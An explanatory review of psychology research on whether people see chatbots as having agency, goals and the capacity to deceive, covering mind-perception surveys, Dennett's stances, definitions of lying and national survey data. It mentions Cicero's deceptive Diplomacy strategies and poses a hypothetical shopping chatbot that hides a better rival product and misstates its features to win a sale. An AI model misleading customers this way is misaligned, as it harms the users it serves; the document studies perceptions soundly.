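# Whether people see chatbots as agents with goals, intentions and the capacity to deceive

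## Agency, experience and intention: the terms and the 2007 survey behind them

Mind perception is the judgment that another entity has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. People make this judgment about adults, babies, pets, gods, companies and machines. Psychologists usually divide it into perceived agency and perceived experience. Perceived agency is how much an entity seems able to plan, act and control itself. Perceived experience is how much it seems able to sense and feel things such as pain, pleasure or fear.

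Modern chatbots such as ChatGPT are conversational programs that run on large language models, systems that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Language usually comes from people who mean something by it, so fluent text can lead readers to infer a mind behind it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) think that knowing a computer produced the words may not be enough to stop this inference. Readers may also attribute intention to the chatbot, meaning they think it gave an answer on purpose to bring about a result. They may then wonder whether the chatbot's goals conflict with their own, and whether it would deceive them to reach those goals. How many people hold such beliefs is a separate question from whether any chatbot has goals.

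Much of the research on these beliefs takes its vocabulary, and often its questionnaire items, from a one-page report published in *Science* in 2007.

### The 2007 survey

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people see minds along a single scale or several. They analysed 2,399 surveys completed by 2,040 people on a public website. Visitors found the site through links from other research groups and lists of online psychology studies. Participants were 30 years old on average, 64 percent were female, 78 percent were white and 70 percent were Christian. The sample was large, but it was made up of volunteers and was not representative.

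Respondents judged 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were three animals (a frog, a family dog and a wild chimpanzee), a woman who had recently died, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each character came with a picture and a short description. Respondents read that Kismet perceives social signals by sight and sound and responds with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles". It could not hold a conversation, which matters when researchers compare its score with a chatbot's.

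Each survey covered one question. A respondent who picked the survey on pain, for example, went through all 78 pairs of the 13 characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain, or whether both were equally capable. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents never rated a character on its own, so Kismet's score for planning shows how it compared with the other 12 characters, including a frog, a baby and God.

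The team then averaged the answers, which left 13 numbers for each capacity, one per character. Two capacities correlate if they put the characters in much the same order, and the team used factor analysis to find a few underlying scales, called factors, that could account for all the correlations. A capacity's loading, which can run from −1 to 1, measures how closely it follows one of those factors. Two factors passed the usual cut-off, an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that each accounted for more variance than a single capacity would. The first, which Gray and colleagues named Experience, had an eigenvalue of 15.85 and accounted for 88 percent of the variance. The second, Agency, had an eigenvalue of 1.46 and accounted for 8 percent.

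Those percentages look lopsided because they describe the factors before rotation, a step that turns the axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. Squaring and adding the loadings that the team published for the rotated factors gives each factor about 48 percent of the variance. The unrotated first factor is something like a general amount of mind, and the names "experience" and "agency" fit only the rotated factors.

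Eleven capacities fell under experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other seven fell under agency. God scored high on agency and low on experience. The report shows the robot's position only as a point on a graph. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, describe that position as very low on experience and middling on agency.

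The two factors also correlated with different moral judgments. When respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). When they chose which one it would pain them more to harm, the correlation was much stronger with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). This is why many later authors treat agency as the part of mind perception that matters for blame. The term for the judgment itself is perceived moral agency, meaning the degree to which an entity seems able to do right or wrong and to deserve blame.

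Republican respondents attributed less agency to the robot than Democrats did. This difference deserves little weight by itself, because Gray and colleagues ran 234 comparisons of this kind and found 23 statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about a dozen at the usual threshold.

### What the agency factor contains

The capacities listed under agency matter more than the factor's name for finding out whether people think a chatbot has goals.

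| Capacity | What respondents compared | Loading on agency | Loading on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | restraint over desires, emotions or impulses | .97 | .18 |
| Morality | telling right from wrong and trying to do right | .93 | .35 |
| Memory | remembering things | .91 | .33 |
| Emotion recognition | understanding how others feel | .83 | .54 |
| Planning | making plans and working toward a goal | .82 | .55 |
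| Communication | conveying thoughts or feelings | .74 | .66 |
| Thought | thinking | .73 | .68 |

Planning is the only one of the seven agency capacities whose description includes a goal, and four others load more strongly on agency. A program that stores every conversation deserves a high rating for memory even if it has no goals. Thought and communication load only slightly more strongly on agency than on experience.

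No survey item concerns selfish motives or deceit. The closest to a motive is desire, which the survey explained as longing or hoping for things. Desire loads more on experience (.76) than on agency (.64), so a respondent who thinks that a machine wants something mainly raises its experience score. The morality item may even lower the agency score of a chatbot that people distrust, because someone who believes it would lie for profit has good reason to rate it low on trying to do right. In principle, a chatbot that people see as scheming could get the same agency score as one that they see as well-meaning but unintelligent.

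None of this was a fault in 2007, when the aim was to map how people see minds in general, but it becomes a problem when researchers apply the items to chatbots and readers take "agency" to mean having goals. Banks and Li (2026) still used the items in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, with participants recruited at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. They then read a description that either credited an AI companion with a mind or denied it one, chatted with the companion for 15 minutes, and rated it at 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience.

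A score of 3.92 is almost exactly at the middle of the scale. What we can infer from it about goals depends on how people's judgments of the different capacities are related, and psychologists disagree about that.

### One dimension, two, three or five

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue for a single dimension. In four studies, psychology students in Sydney rated 40 entities (43 in the last study) on six to nine capacities, with every student rating every entity on every capacity. The entities included a rock, a chair, a whale, a murderer, "you", Google and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The team averaged the ratings across students and used nine statistical procedures to estimate the number of dimensions, running each on 500 resampled versions of the data. All nine procedures indicated one dimension in two of the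 studies, and eight of the nine did in the other two. A single component explained between 80 and 85 percent of the variance.

If that is right, a chatbot's agency score roughly measures how much mind of any kind people attribute to it. A lower score for experience would only mean that people attribute hunger and joy less readily than memory, whatever they are judging.

This may not settle the matter for chatbots. Three of the four samples had fewer than 40 students. The students rated only three of the seven agency capacities (memory, self-control and morality), so their ratings could not show whether planning would form a dimension with any other capacity. The entities also included both a rock and an adult human, which makes one large dimension likely because the difference between those two obscures any finer differences. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that including more capacities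 might change the structure.

Weisman and colleagues found three dimensions after changing the task. In the 2007 survey, each respondent compared characters on a single capacity. That method shows clearly how people rank characters, but it gives only indirect evidence about which capacities people think belong together. Weisman's team instead asked participants to rate an entity on 40 capacities, each from 0 to 6. In the first study, about 400 people judged either a beetle or a robot. The second study repeated this with about 400 more people, the third had participants judge the beetle and robot side by side, and in the fourth, 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult. All four studies produced the same three groups of capacities, which the team called body (hunger, pain, fear), heart (embarrassment, guilt, pride) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices).

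The abilities in the old agency factor no longer grouped together. Understanding how others feel, telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint fell under the heart, while remembering things, communicating and working toward a goal fell under the mind. Having intentions loaded to some extent on all three groups and, in three of the four studies, most strongly on the body, alongside hunger and tiredness. Weisman and colleagues suspect that people connect intentions and free will with the way living things move on their own.

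They also checked that the task was responsible for the different result. Two dimensions close to agency and experience reappeared when 248 people repeated the 2007 comparisons, and again when 549 people compared the 13 characters on the longer list of 40 capacities. The 2007 result is therefore solid as a description of how people rank different beings. A typical chatbot study uses the other design, in which each participant rates one system on many capacities.

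On the three-part view, 3.92 may well be an average of high marks for remembering and communicating and low marks for moral sense and self-restraint. People who are willing to say that a machine works toward a goal are also not necessarily willing to say that it has intentions. Ratings of language models are consistent with this. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge about 40 capacities. Most participants first watched a short video about such models. The capacities again fell into three groups. On a seven-point scale, the cognitive group, which included reasoning, remembering and doing computations, averaged 4.60, the emotional group 1.75 and the physiological group 1.12. Having intentions fell into the emotional group, together with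 free will, holding beliefs and self-awareness. Participants were therefore fairly willing to grant language models intelligence, but they grouped intentions with the capacities they mostly denied them.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also finds mainly three dimensions, though the paper offers a questionnaire that can yield five. Malle objects that the 2007 agency factor is a mixture, since emotion recognition, memory and morality are not obviously about acting. With larger and more varied lists of capacities, ratings of what humans, animals and robots can do grouped into affect, "moral and mental regulation", and "reality interaction", which covers perceiving, learning, communicating and moving. Five dimensions appeared when 159 people were asked which capacities they would *want* a home or military robot to have. Affect then divided into negative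 feelings and positive social ones, and moral thinking separated from understanding other people. In the same study, another 304 people judged what an adult, a child or a robot can do, and their ratings again produced three dimensions.

The two three-part schemes group goals with different abilities. Malle finds planning and setting goals on the same dimension as deliberating, choosing and having values, while Weisman's team finds working toward a goal among perception and memory. People who credit a chatbot with plans will therefore tend to credit it with some moral judgment too if Malle is right, or with a good memory if Weisman's team is right. The wording may explain part of the difference, because a person can describe a thermostat as "working toward a goal" but not as "setting goals". The five-part result also shows that what people hope for in a machine has a different structure from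 what they think it can do, so a questionnaire's results may depend on which of the two it measures.

Studies of robots have also found that morality doesn't always group with agency. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot called George on nearly all the 2007 capacities initially formed three groups, with morality and the understanding of emotion in a separate group from agency. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found two factors again, but morality grouped with experience, and planning had the highest loading on agency. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023) supports the original two dimensions, which fitted the ratings of 181 people.

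The number of dimensions that studies find will probably keep varying with the entities, the items and the task. Whenever there are two or more, an average over the seven agency capacities is a poor guide to whether people think a chatbot has goals. Answers to the single items on planning and intentions are a better guide.

### Dennett's three stances

Rating scales record what people think a thing can do. Other research looks at how people explain what it did, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance uses the state of the parts and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance considers what the thing was made to do and assumes that it works as it should. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, illustrates these two with a clock. You could predict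 what the hands will show in fifteen minutes by applying physics to the wheels, but it is much easier to rely on the fact that somebody designed the clock to tell the time. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires and works out what it would rationally do. Dennett's favourite case was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, and few opponents know its program, but anyone who plays chess can assume that it wants to win and look for the best move.

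All three stances can be applied to a chatbot's answer. On the physical stance, the answer is the outcome of electrical events in a data centre; on the design stance, it is the sort of answer that the developers trained the chatbot to give; on the intentional stance, the chatbot gave it because it wanted to please the user. An explanation of either of the first two kinds is a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system works or was built without referring to beliefs or desires. The physical and design stances are not always easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues assign an account of how language models generate text to the physical stance, whereas Dennett, in his chess example, assigns knowledge of the program to the design stance. A design explanation can also refer to someone else's desires, as in "It does that because the company wants sales", which explains a machine by its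 design but ascribes a desire to the company.

The intentional stance is a strategy, and a person can use it without believing that the thing they are describing has intentions. Someone who says that a chess computer wants the queen may, if asked, say they didn't mean it literally. Experiments on how people explain a language model's behaviour need to account for this ambiguity.

### What lying and strategic deception require

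On the traditional philosophical definition, a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. A liar must therefore have both a belief about the matter and an intention about what the hearer will believe, but the statement is a lie even if the hearer doesn't believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can lie under oath to a court that already knows the truth, but they still require the speaker to say something they do not believe.

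Deception differs from lying in two ways. It has to succeed, meaning that the person ends up believing something false, and it doesn't require a false statement. A seller can deceive a buyer by mentioning a product's three good reviews and leaving out the forty bad ones.

Strategic deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief because it serves a goal. This excludes mistakes, such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours because its information is out of date. Current chatbots make such mistakes often enough that a user who catches a false statement could attribute it to either error or intent, and the statement may look the same in both cases.

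The goal in this definition does not have to be selfish. People deceive friends to keep a birthday party secret, and employees deceive customers to benefit the firm. Perceived self-interest is the separate belief that an entity pursues its own ends, which may conflict with the user's. A person can suspect a chatbot of deception without suspecting it of self-interest. The reverse is also possible, since an openly selfish negotiator may never say anything misleading. Experiments have directly tested whether ordinary people are willing to use the word "lie" for what a machine does.

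### Four beliefs about one recommendation

People who say a chatbot "has goals" or "could deceive me" may hold several distinct beliefs, including that it can plan, that it has a goal in this exchange, that the goal is its own, and that it would mislead them to reach it.

For example, a headphone company might put a shopping chatbot on its website. A customer wants a pair for running, for less than $100. The chatbot asks whether the customer runs in the rain and whether earbuds tend to fall out, then recommends the company's own $95 model. It does not mention a rival's model that costs $70 and resists water better.

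A customer may believe only that the assistant can plan. On this view, the assistant can work out which question to ask first and how to use the answer, much as navigation software works out a route. It put the questions in a sensible order and matched the answers to a list of products. This belief is about a capacity, and it is the only one of the four beliefs that the 2007 survey addresses, through its single item on planning.

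Another customer thinks that the assistant had a goal in the exchange and that its questions were leading up to a sale from the start. Someone can believe that a chatbot is able to plan without believing that it had a goal when it answered, just as a person who can play chess is not always trying to win a game. Surveys that ask what chatbots can do in general do not measure whether people think a chatbot had a goal in a particular exchange.

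If the customer thinks the assistant was trying to make a sale, the most obvious reading is that the goal was the company's and the assistant was carrying it out. Freire and colleagues call such a system an "agentic tool", which acts with some independence while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. To see the goal as the assistant's own, the customer would have to believe something stronger, for instance that the assistant would prefer a sale even if the company had no interest in one, or that it recommends what sells in order to stay in service. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that researchers usually understand autonomy in this stronger sense, as choice based on self-determined desires, values or goals.

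Some researchers use the word "agency" for this belief alone. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* uses a scale from an earlier study that defines perceived agency as self-motivated intentions that go beyond what algorithms, programmers, manufacturers or owners lay down. A customer who thinks the assistant is clever but only serves the company could rate it high on the 2007 items for planning, memory and communication, and very low on this scale. Studies that define "perceived agency" differently can therefore report opposite findings about it and both be correct.

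Researchers use a related term, source orientation, for whom a user takes to be speaking, which could be the machine itself, its programmer or its company. A customer who thinks the company is speaking is already inclined to see the recommendation as serving the company's goal.

Finally, the customer may think the assistant would mislead them to get the sale. Suppose they ask about the rival's headphones, and it wrongly answers that those are not water-resistant. A customer who thinks the assistant would mislead them takes this for a lie, while one who doesn't may blame a gap in the product data. It could also be that someone in the company's marketing department wrote the false claim into the catalogue and the assistant repeated it, which would make that person the deceiver. Leaving out the rival's headphones in the first place was already misleading if the aim was to make the customer think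 nothing better was on sale.

Believing that a chatbot would mislead people to reach a goal means believing that it has a goal in the exchange. That goal need not be its own, and many suspicious customers would probably say that the assistant deceives on the company's behalf. Customers who blame the company can take the same question to a chatbot that sells nothing. They would have less reason to expect the next chatbot to be better if they thought the first was pursuing a goal of its own.

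## How ChatGPT was rated beside 25 other entities

The 2007 survey included only one machine, which could not hold a conversation. In a study presented at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, 975 people in the United States rated 26 entities, 14 of which were AI systems. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online research, and the sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity.

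ChatGPT was one of three chatbots on the list, along with Replika, which offers companionship, and Wysa, which offers mental health support. The list also included two voice assistants (Alexa and Siri), two game-playing programs (AlphaZero and Cicero), the image generator DALL-E, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, and AgentGPT, a program that breaks a task into steps and carries them out. The four robots were a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a four-legged inspection robot called Spot, a humanoid called Sophia and a robotic puppy called Jennie. The 12 other entities were an adult human, a toddler, five animals, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

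Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the entities, so nearly 500 people rated each one. They gave ratings from 0 to 100 on four scales, each made up of two questions. For agency, the questions were how far the entity could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. The agency score was the average of the two answers. The experience scale covered feelings such as pleasure and pain. The other two scales measured perceived moral agency and moral patiency, the degree to which others can treat an entity rightly or wrongly.

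### Between a hard drive and a chicken

Comparing 26 entities on one scale involves 325 pairs, some of which would differ by chance. The researchers corrected for this, and "no clear difference" below means a difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

| Scale | Range across the 14 AI systems | Adult human | Where ChatGPT came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 21.85 (Jennie) to 39.42 (Cicero) | 93.72 | above a hard drive, below a chicken |
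| Experience | 4.86 (Roomba) to 16.87 (Jennie) | 96.93 | no clear difference from a rock or a hard drive |
| Moral agency | 23.20 (Roomba) to 54.58 (Tesla car) | 94.28 | no clear difference from a cat |
| Moral patiency | 18.41 (Roomba) to 35.92 (Jennie) | 95.39 | above a hard drive, far below an ant |

Participants rated ChatGPT's agency roughly in the middle of the AI systems, with no clear difference from Replika or Wysa. They thought it more capable of planning and self-control than an object but less so than any of the animals, and they thought it had almost no feelings. They rated ChatGPT well below a cat on every scale except moral agency, where the two were level.

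The animals also show that the agency score measures more than planning. All 14 AI systems scored well below an ant, yet there was no clear difference between Cicero and a toddler, so the ant must have outscored the toddler. Probably few people think an ant plans better than a two-year-old. The self-control question may have lowered the toddler's score, since toddlers have little self-control. The descriptions may also have contributed, because participants read that ants build nests, find food and defend their colony, which sounds purposeful, while the toddler could walk, talk in simple sentences and explore.

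The corporation scored high on agency, low on experience and very high on moral agency. The AI systems had a weaker version of the same profile, and the researchers suggest that people may increasingly come to see AI as they see corporations. They think a negotiating program might resemble a for-profit company, and a mental health chatbot a non-profit. A company is a familiar example of something that pursues its own ends without feeling anything, so people who are sure that ChatGPT feels nothing could still think it has ends of its own. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought this.

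Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, psychologists ran a similar exercise with 24 characters, including real and fictional robots. Participants rated the robots as a group below humans on both agency and experience, but the ratings varied widely between robots, even with the fictional ones left out. Ratings also varied with participants' age, which the psychologists took as a possible sign of a generational shift. They thought it was promising to build robots that people perceive as able to feel.

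The 2025 ratings give that idea less support. Jennie, which is built to look and move like a real puppy, had the highest experience score of any AI system, but it was only 16.87. ChatGPT did not clearly differ from Alexa or Siri in experience. It may have rated slightly higher than they did in agency, because it scored below the four highest-rated systems by a small margin, while the two voice assistants scored below those systems by at least a medium margin.

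### Cicero

Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. Participants read that it could "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies" to compete with the best human players. They gave it the highest agency score of any AI system, but for moral agency it clearly outscored only two of the other 13, AlphaZero and the Roomba.

People who had just read that Cicero deceives its opponents judged it to be a capable planner but still placed it among the systems least able to do right or wrong. The most likely reason is that its deception happens in Diplomacy, a game where bluffing is part of play and players lose only the match. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, was also rated high in agency and low in moral agency, without any mention of deception.

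Participants saw no clear difference between the chatbots Wysa and ChatGPT in agency or experience, but they gave Wysa more moral agency. They had read that Wysa helps people manage emotional challenges and that ChatGPT answers questions. The researchers suggest that moral agency depends partly on the harm a system could do, which would also explain why the Tesla car ranked first. A system's purpose and potential for harm seem to have mattered more than its ability to plan.

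So people can see something as a planner without seeing it as a wrongdoer, at least when it is planning moves in a board game. They may not be as relaxed about a shopping chatbot that plans how to make a sale, because there a lie costs the customer money.

Moral agency scores are also a limited measure of suspicion, because thinking that something can do wrong is different from expecting it to. Wysa's high score does not show that people expect it to do wrong. Cicero could get a low score from someone who thinks its lies are harmless, or from someone who thinks it is ruthless but believes a program cannot be responsible for anything. Some people may even expect a more intelligent machine to behave better. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* treats this inference from intelligence to morality as an apparent misconception and investigates it in nine preregistered studies with 3,895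 participants.

There is not yet much other research to check these scores against. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) review 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* and note that a direct measure of perceived moral agency is recent and few researchers have used it. Much of the evidence is indirect, such as blame.

### How far perceived agency predicts moral agency

Although Cicero combined high agency with low moral agency, the two did go together across individual ratings. The researchers fitted a regression to 6,893 ratings of the AI systems, with this result:

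predicted moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

With experience scores equal, the model predicts that a rating 10 points higher on agency will be 2.8 points higher on moral agency, a coefficient of 0.28. Because the model allowed each participant and each system to have its own baseline, this coefficient mostly reflects differences around those baselines. For example, someone who sees more planning and self-control in ChatGPT than other people do also tends to give it more moral agency. This pattern can hold even if Cicero has a low baseline for everyone.

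The link is weak, however. Agency and experience together accounted for 11 percent of the variance in moral agency. Cicero, the AI system rated highest in agency, scored about 18 points above Jennie, the lowest. That difference predicts a gap of only 5 points in moral agency, whereas the actual gap between the Tesla car and the Roomba was 31 points.

The first number in the equation is the moral agency rating, about 32, that would be expected from a participant who gave an AI system zero for both agency and experience. Some people may think that a thing can be responsible for harm without having much of a mind. Others may have been thinking of the company behind the system. The researchers acknowledge that their two questions could not fully separate the system from its owners and developers, but after a supplementary analysis they thought this was unlikely to explain the findings.

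In the 2007 survey, judgments about punishment followed agency much more closely than experience. For the AI systems, the two mattered about equally. When the researchers added the 12 other entities to the model, moral agency was less closely tied to agency, and more closely tied to experience, for AI than for everything else. Few participants credited AI systems with feelings, but those who did seem to have taken them more seriously as moral agents.

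A regression like this cannot show that perceiving more agency causes people to attribute more responsibility. Three experiments on machines that injure people provide stronger evidence. In two of them, participants attributed more agency to a machine, and blamed it more for an accident, when the text called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". In the third, they attributed more agency and more blame to a sophisticated military robot than to a simpler one. The experimenters found no sign that perceived experience explained the extra blame. This may conflict with the regression, or blaming a robot for a particular accident may be a different judgment from rating what it is capable of in general.

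### What the participants had to go on

Participants in the 26-entity study did not talk to ChatGPT as part of it. They were unfamiliar with several of the AI systems and had little to judge those by except a picture and two sentences. The wording could easily have influenced their ratings. They read that AlphaZero develops "advanced gaming strategies" and that ChatGPT can engage in conversation, answer questions and provide information. Only the AlphaZero description sounds like planning, and AlphaZero scored higher on agency.

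Wording cannot fully explain the ratings, though. The Roomba was described as cleaning autonomously and without human help, yet participants gave it clearly less agency than AlphaZero. AgentGPT's description was closest to the planning question, since it mentioned achieving complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks. AgentGPT scored higher than ChatGPT but did not come first. Participants probably combined the descriptions with what they already believed about vacuum cleaners, cars and chess computers.

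ChatGPT may have scored lower because participants rated it on the same 100-point scale as an adult human and a chimpanzee, which gave them good reason to leave plenty of room above a chatbot. Banks and Li's participants, who rated only an AI companion they had just chatted with, placed it near the middle of the agency scale, whereas no AI system in the 26-entity study reached 40 out of 100. The questions differed too, because Banks and Li also asked about capacities such as memory and communication. A researcher could therefore report that people see "moderate" or "low" agency in chatbots depending on what else was in the questionnaire.

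Using two questions per scale kept the survey short enough for people to rate 13 entities, and the researchers accept that more questions would have measured each idea more fully. The choice of questions is a particular problem for agency, because it is not obvious how to rate self-control in something that may have no impulses. One participant might give ChatGPT 0 because it has nothing to resist, and another might give it 90 because it never loses its temper, even if they agree entirely about what ChatGPT is like. Since self-control makes up half of the agency score, an average of 30 for agency could come with a planning score anywhere from 0 to 60.

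Even a mean rating for planning alone would not show how much people disagree. A chatbot would average 30 if everyone rated it 30, meaning they all thought it could plan a little. It would also average 30 if three in ten people rated it 100, convinced that it plans as well as anyone, and the rest rated it 0.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, a study mainly of how chatbots should apologise, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 Prolific workers about all seven of the 2007 agency capacities. The mean score was 3.77, which they call moderate, but the standard deviation of 1.42 suggests that people differed widely on whether chatbots have agency. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in six would have been below 2.4 and another one in six above 5.1.

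When participants explained their ratings, about 66 percent described chatbots in mechanistic terms, 30 percent said that chatbots lack emotions, and 15 percent said that AI is improving (an answer could fall into more than one category). One person who scored chatbots at 3.14 wrote that a chatbot is a computer program making suggestions from patterns, and that data is "key, that's all". Another gave 4.0 and explained that AI is always progressing, adding "I may be wrong". Their scores were less than a point apart, although the first person had a settled view of what a chatbot is and the second was unsure.

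Ashktorab and colleagues included planning and prediction in the mechanistic category, along with information processing and memory storage. A participant who wrote that chatbots make plans could therefore be among the 66 percent who saw them as machinery. People can consistently see a chatbot as machinery and also think it has goals, so we can't infer from that percentage how many of the group would deny that it has goals.

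## National surveys on whether language models have goals, motives and a wish for power

In 2023, the nonprofit Sentience Institute asked American adults directly whether systems such as ChatGPT have goals and motives of their own, using a sample that resembled the population. Direct questions are necessary because someone can think that ChatGPT plans well and still deny that it wants anything. The survey is part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series, which the institute has run since 2021.

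### How the survey works

AIMS is mainly about how people see sentient AI (AI with feelings) and how they think others should treat it. Its main questionnaire has 86 questions. According to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), 1,232 adults answered it in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Each wave had a new sample, so the series can track changes in the population's average but not in individual people's views.

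The participants come from commercial survey panels such as those of Ipsos and Dynata. The team recruits people to match the US population on age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income, and then weights the answers to correct any remaining mismatch (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The correction is small. In 2024, the 1,099 weighted answers were as precise as 1,023 unweighted ones. The sample can still be unusual in other ways, since it contains only people willing to join a survey panel.

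The team asked about language models' goals in a 2023 supplement on AI safety, using a separate sample of 1,099 people, coincidentally the same number as in the 2024 wave. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the results together with those of the 2021 and 2023 main waves.

### The 2023 ratings of language models

Participants rated language models on 14 traits, each from 0 to 100. These nine bear most closely on goals and motives, or are useful for comparison:

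| Trait | Mean rating in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 57.7 |
| Being friendly to humans | 51.4 |
| Having human-safe goals | 45.7 |
| Having self-control | 45.0 |
| Seeking power | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | 42.8 |
| Deciding their own goals | 41.6 |
| Being self-aware | 41.1 |
| Having feelings | 31.9 |

Participants' ratings of language models for goals and motives fell between their ratings for thinking and feeling. On average, they rated the models about 15 points lower for having their own motivations than for thinking analytically, but about 11 points higher for having motivations than for having feelings.

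Two of the traits, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals, are close to the strong belief in the headphone example, that the assistant's goal was its own and not just the company's. The means above 40 are surprising because no AI system reached 40 for agency in the 26-entity study, where participants had to rate only planning and self-control. But those participants rated AI systems on the same scale as adult humans and chimpanzees, which probably lowered the scores. The AIMS figures may also be higher because the supplement was about AI safety, which could have made respondents think of machines with dangerous aims.

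Seeking power is the trait closest to perceived self-interest, but someone who thinks technology companies are using language models to gain power might rate it highly without thinking that the model wants power for itself. This might explain why the mean for seeking power is slightly higher than the mean for the model having motivations of its own, which would be odd if everyone took power to be something the model wants. The gap is only 1.3 points, though, and could be due to chance.

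Low ratings for human-safe goals are even harder to interpret, because participants should give them whether they think language models have dangerous goals or no goals at all. The mean of 45.7 therefore can't be used to measure trust. Friendliness ratings have a similar problem, because someone could give a high rating to a chatbot that is always polite while thinking the politeness is a sales technique.

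In 2023 the AIMS team also asked how far the average AI has intentions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean was 4.04, or about 40 out of 100, close to the ratings of language models for motivations and goals. This differs a little from what Chen and colleagues found, since their participants' ratings of intentions went together with ratings of emotions, which were very low. However, the AIMS question was about AI in general, and some participants may have been thinking of robots or self-driving cars.

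### What a mean of 44 could hide

The mean of 44.1 for seeking power could come from most people giving similar ratings, from a split between high and low ratings, or from unsure people choosing the middle of the scale.

Participants disagreed a great deal in these ratings, and many must have answered far from 44. A standard error measures how precisely a survey has estimated a mean, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants. The standard errors here are about 0.92, so the standard deviation must be about 0.92 × √1,099, or 30 points. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 29.

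In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, the standard deviation of scores for chatbots' agency equaled about 24 points on the same scale. Each score was an average of seven answers, which reduces extremes, so the two groups of participants may have disagreed among themselves to about the same extent.

Many of the answers probably still reflect uncertainty. Pauketat and colleagues report that in the 2024 wave, 17 percent of participants answered "yes" when asked whether sentient AIs already exist, 45 percent "no" and 38 percent "not sure". A scale from 0 to 100 has no obvious answer for people who are unsure. Some may choose 50, which makes them indistinguishable from people who think that language models seek power to a moderate degree.

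As an illustration, the same 38 percent might have been unsure about power-seeking and answered 50, while 31 percent answered 3 and 31 percent answered 78. These answers would give a mean of 44.1 and a standard deviation of 30, as in the survey. Almost a third of the public would then be fairly convinced that language models seek power, and a similar share would be almost certain that they don't. Other combinations would fit the published figures equally well, including one with few people at either extreme and the rest spread across the scale.

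In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own from which one perceives and feels things. About half of the respondents estimated the probability that AI systems already had it. Their mean estimate was 16 percent, but the median was 5 percent. At least a quarter of them answered zero, and the top quarter answered 25 percent or more. The mean is misleading here because most people thought it very unlikely, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up.

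The ratings of power-seeking may be lopsided in the same way. A mean of 44 makes it less likely that most people gave ratings near zero, but the median could still be several points lower than the mean. A question with a few labelled answers, such as "yes", "no" and "not sure", would have given a much better idea of how many people hold the belief.

### Whether the whole scale was pulled toward the middle

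The AIMS rating for feelings gives some reason to suspect that the survey's figures are too high overall. The mean was 31.9, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants gave language models the equivalent of 12 or 13 out of 100 for emotional capacities. In the 26-entity study, no AI system reached 17 for experience.

The results for thinking are much closer. Chen and colleagues' participants gave the cognitive capacities the equivalent of 60 out of 100, and the AIMS score for analytic thinking was 57.7. This pattern could have arisen if participants who were unsure, or who moved quickly through a long questionnaire, shifted their answers toward the middle of the scale on every question. That would raise very low scores a lot but barely change scores already near the middle. If this happened, the mean for seeking power is probably too high as well.

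Differences between the participants may explain part of it. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had just watched a video about language models, whereas many AIMS participants had little experience with AI. In 2024, only 29 percent of the national AIMS sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48 percent said they had none of the experiences listed, which included reading a book about AI ethics and discussing AI with friends or family. Such experience was probably no more common in 2023, so many people who rated how far language models seek power may never have used one.

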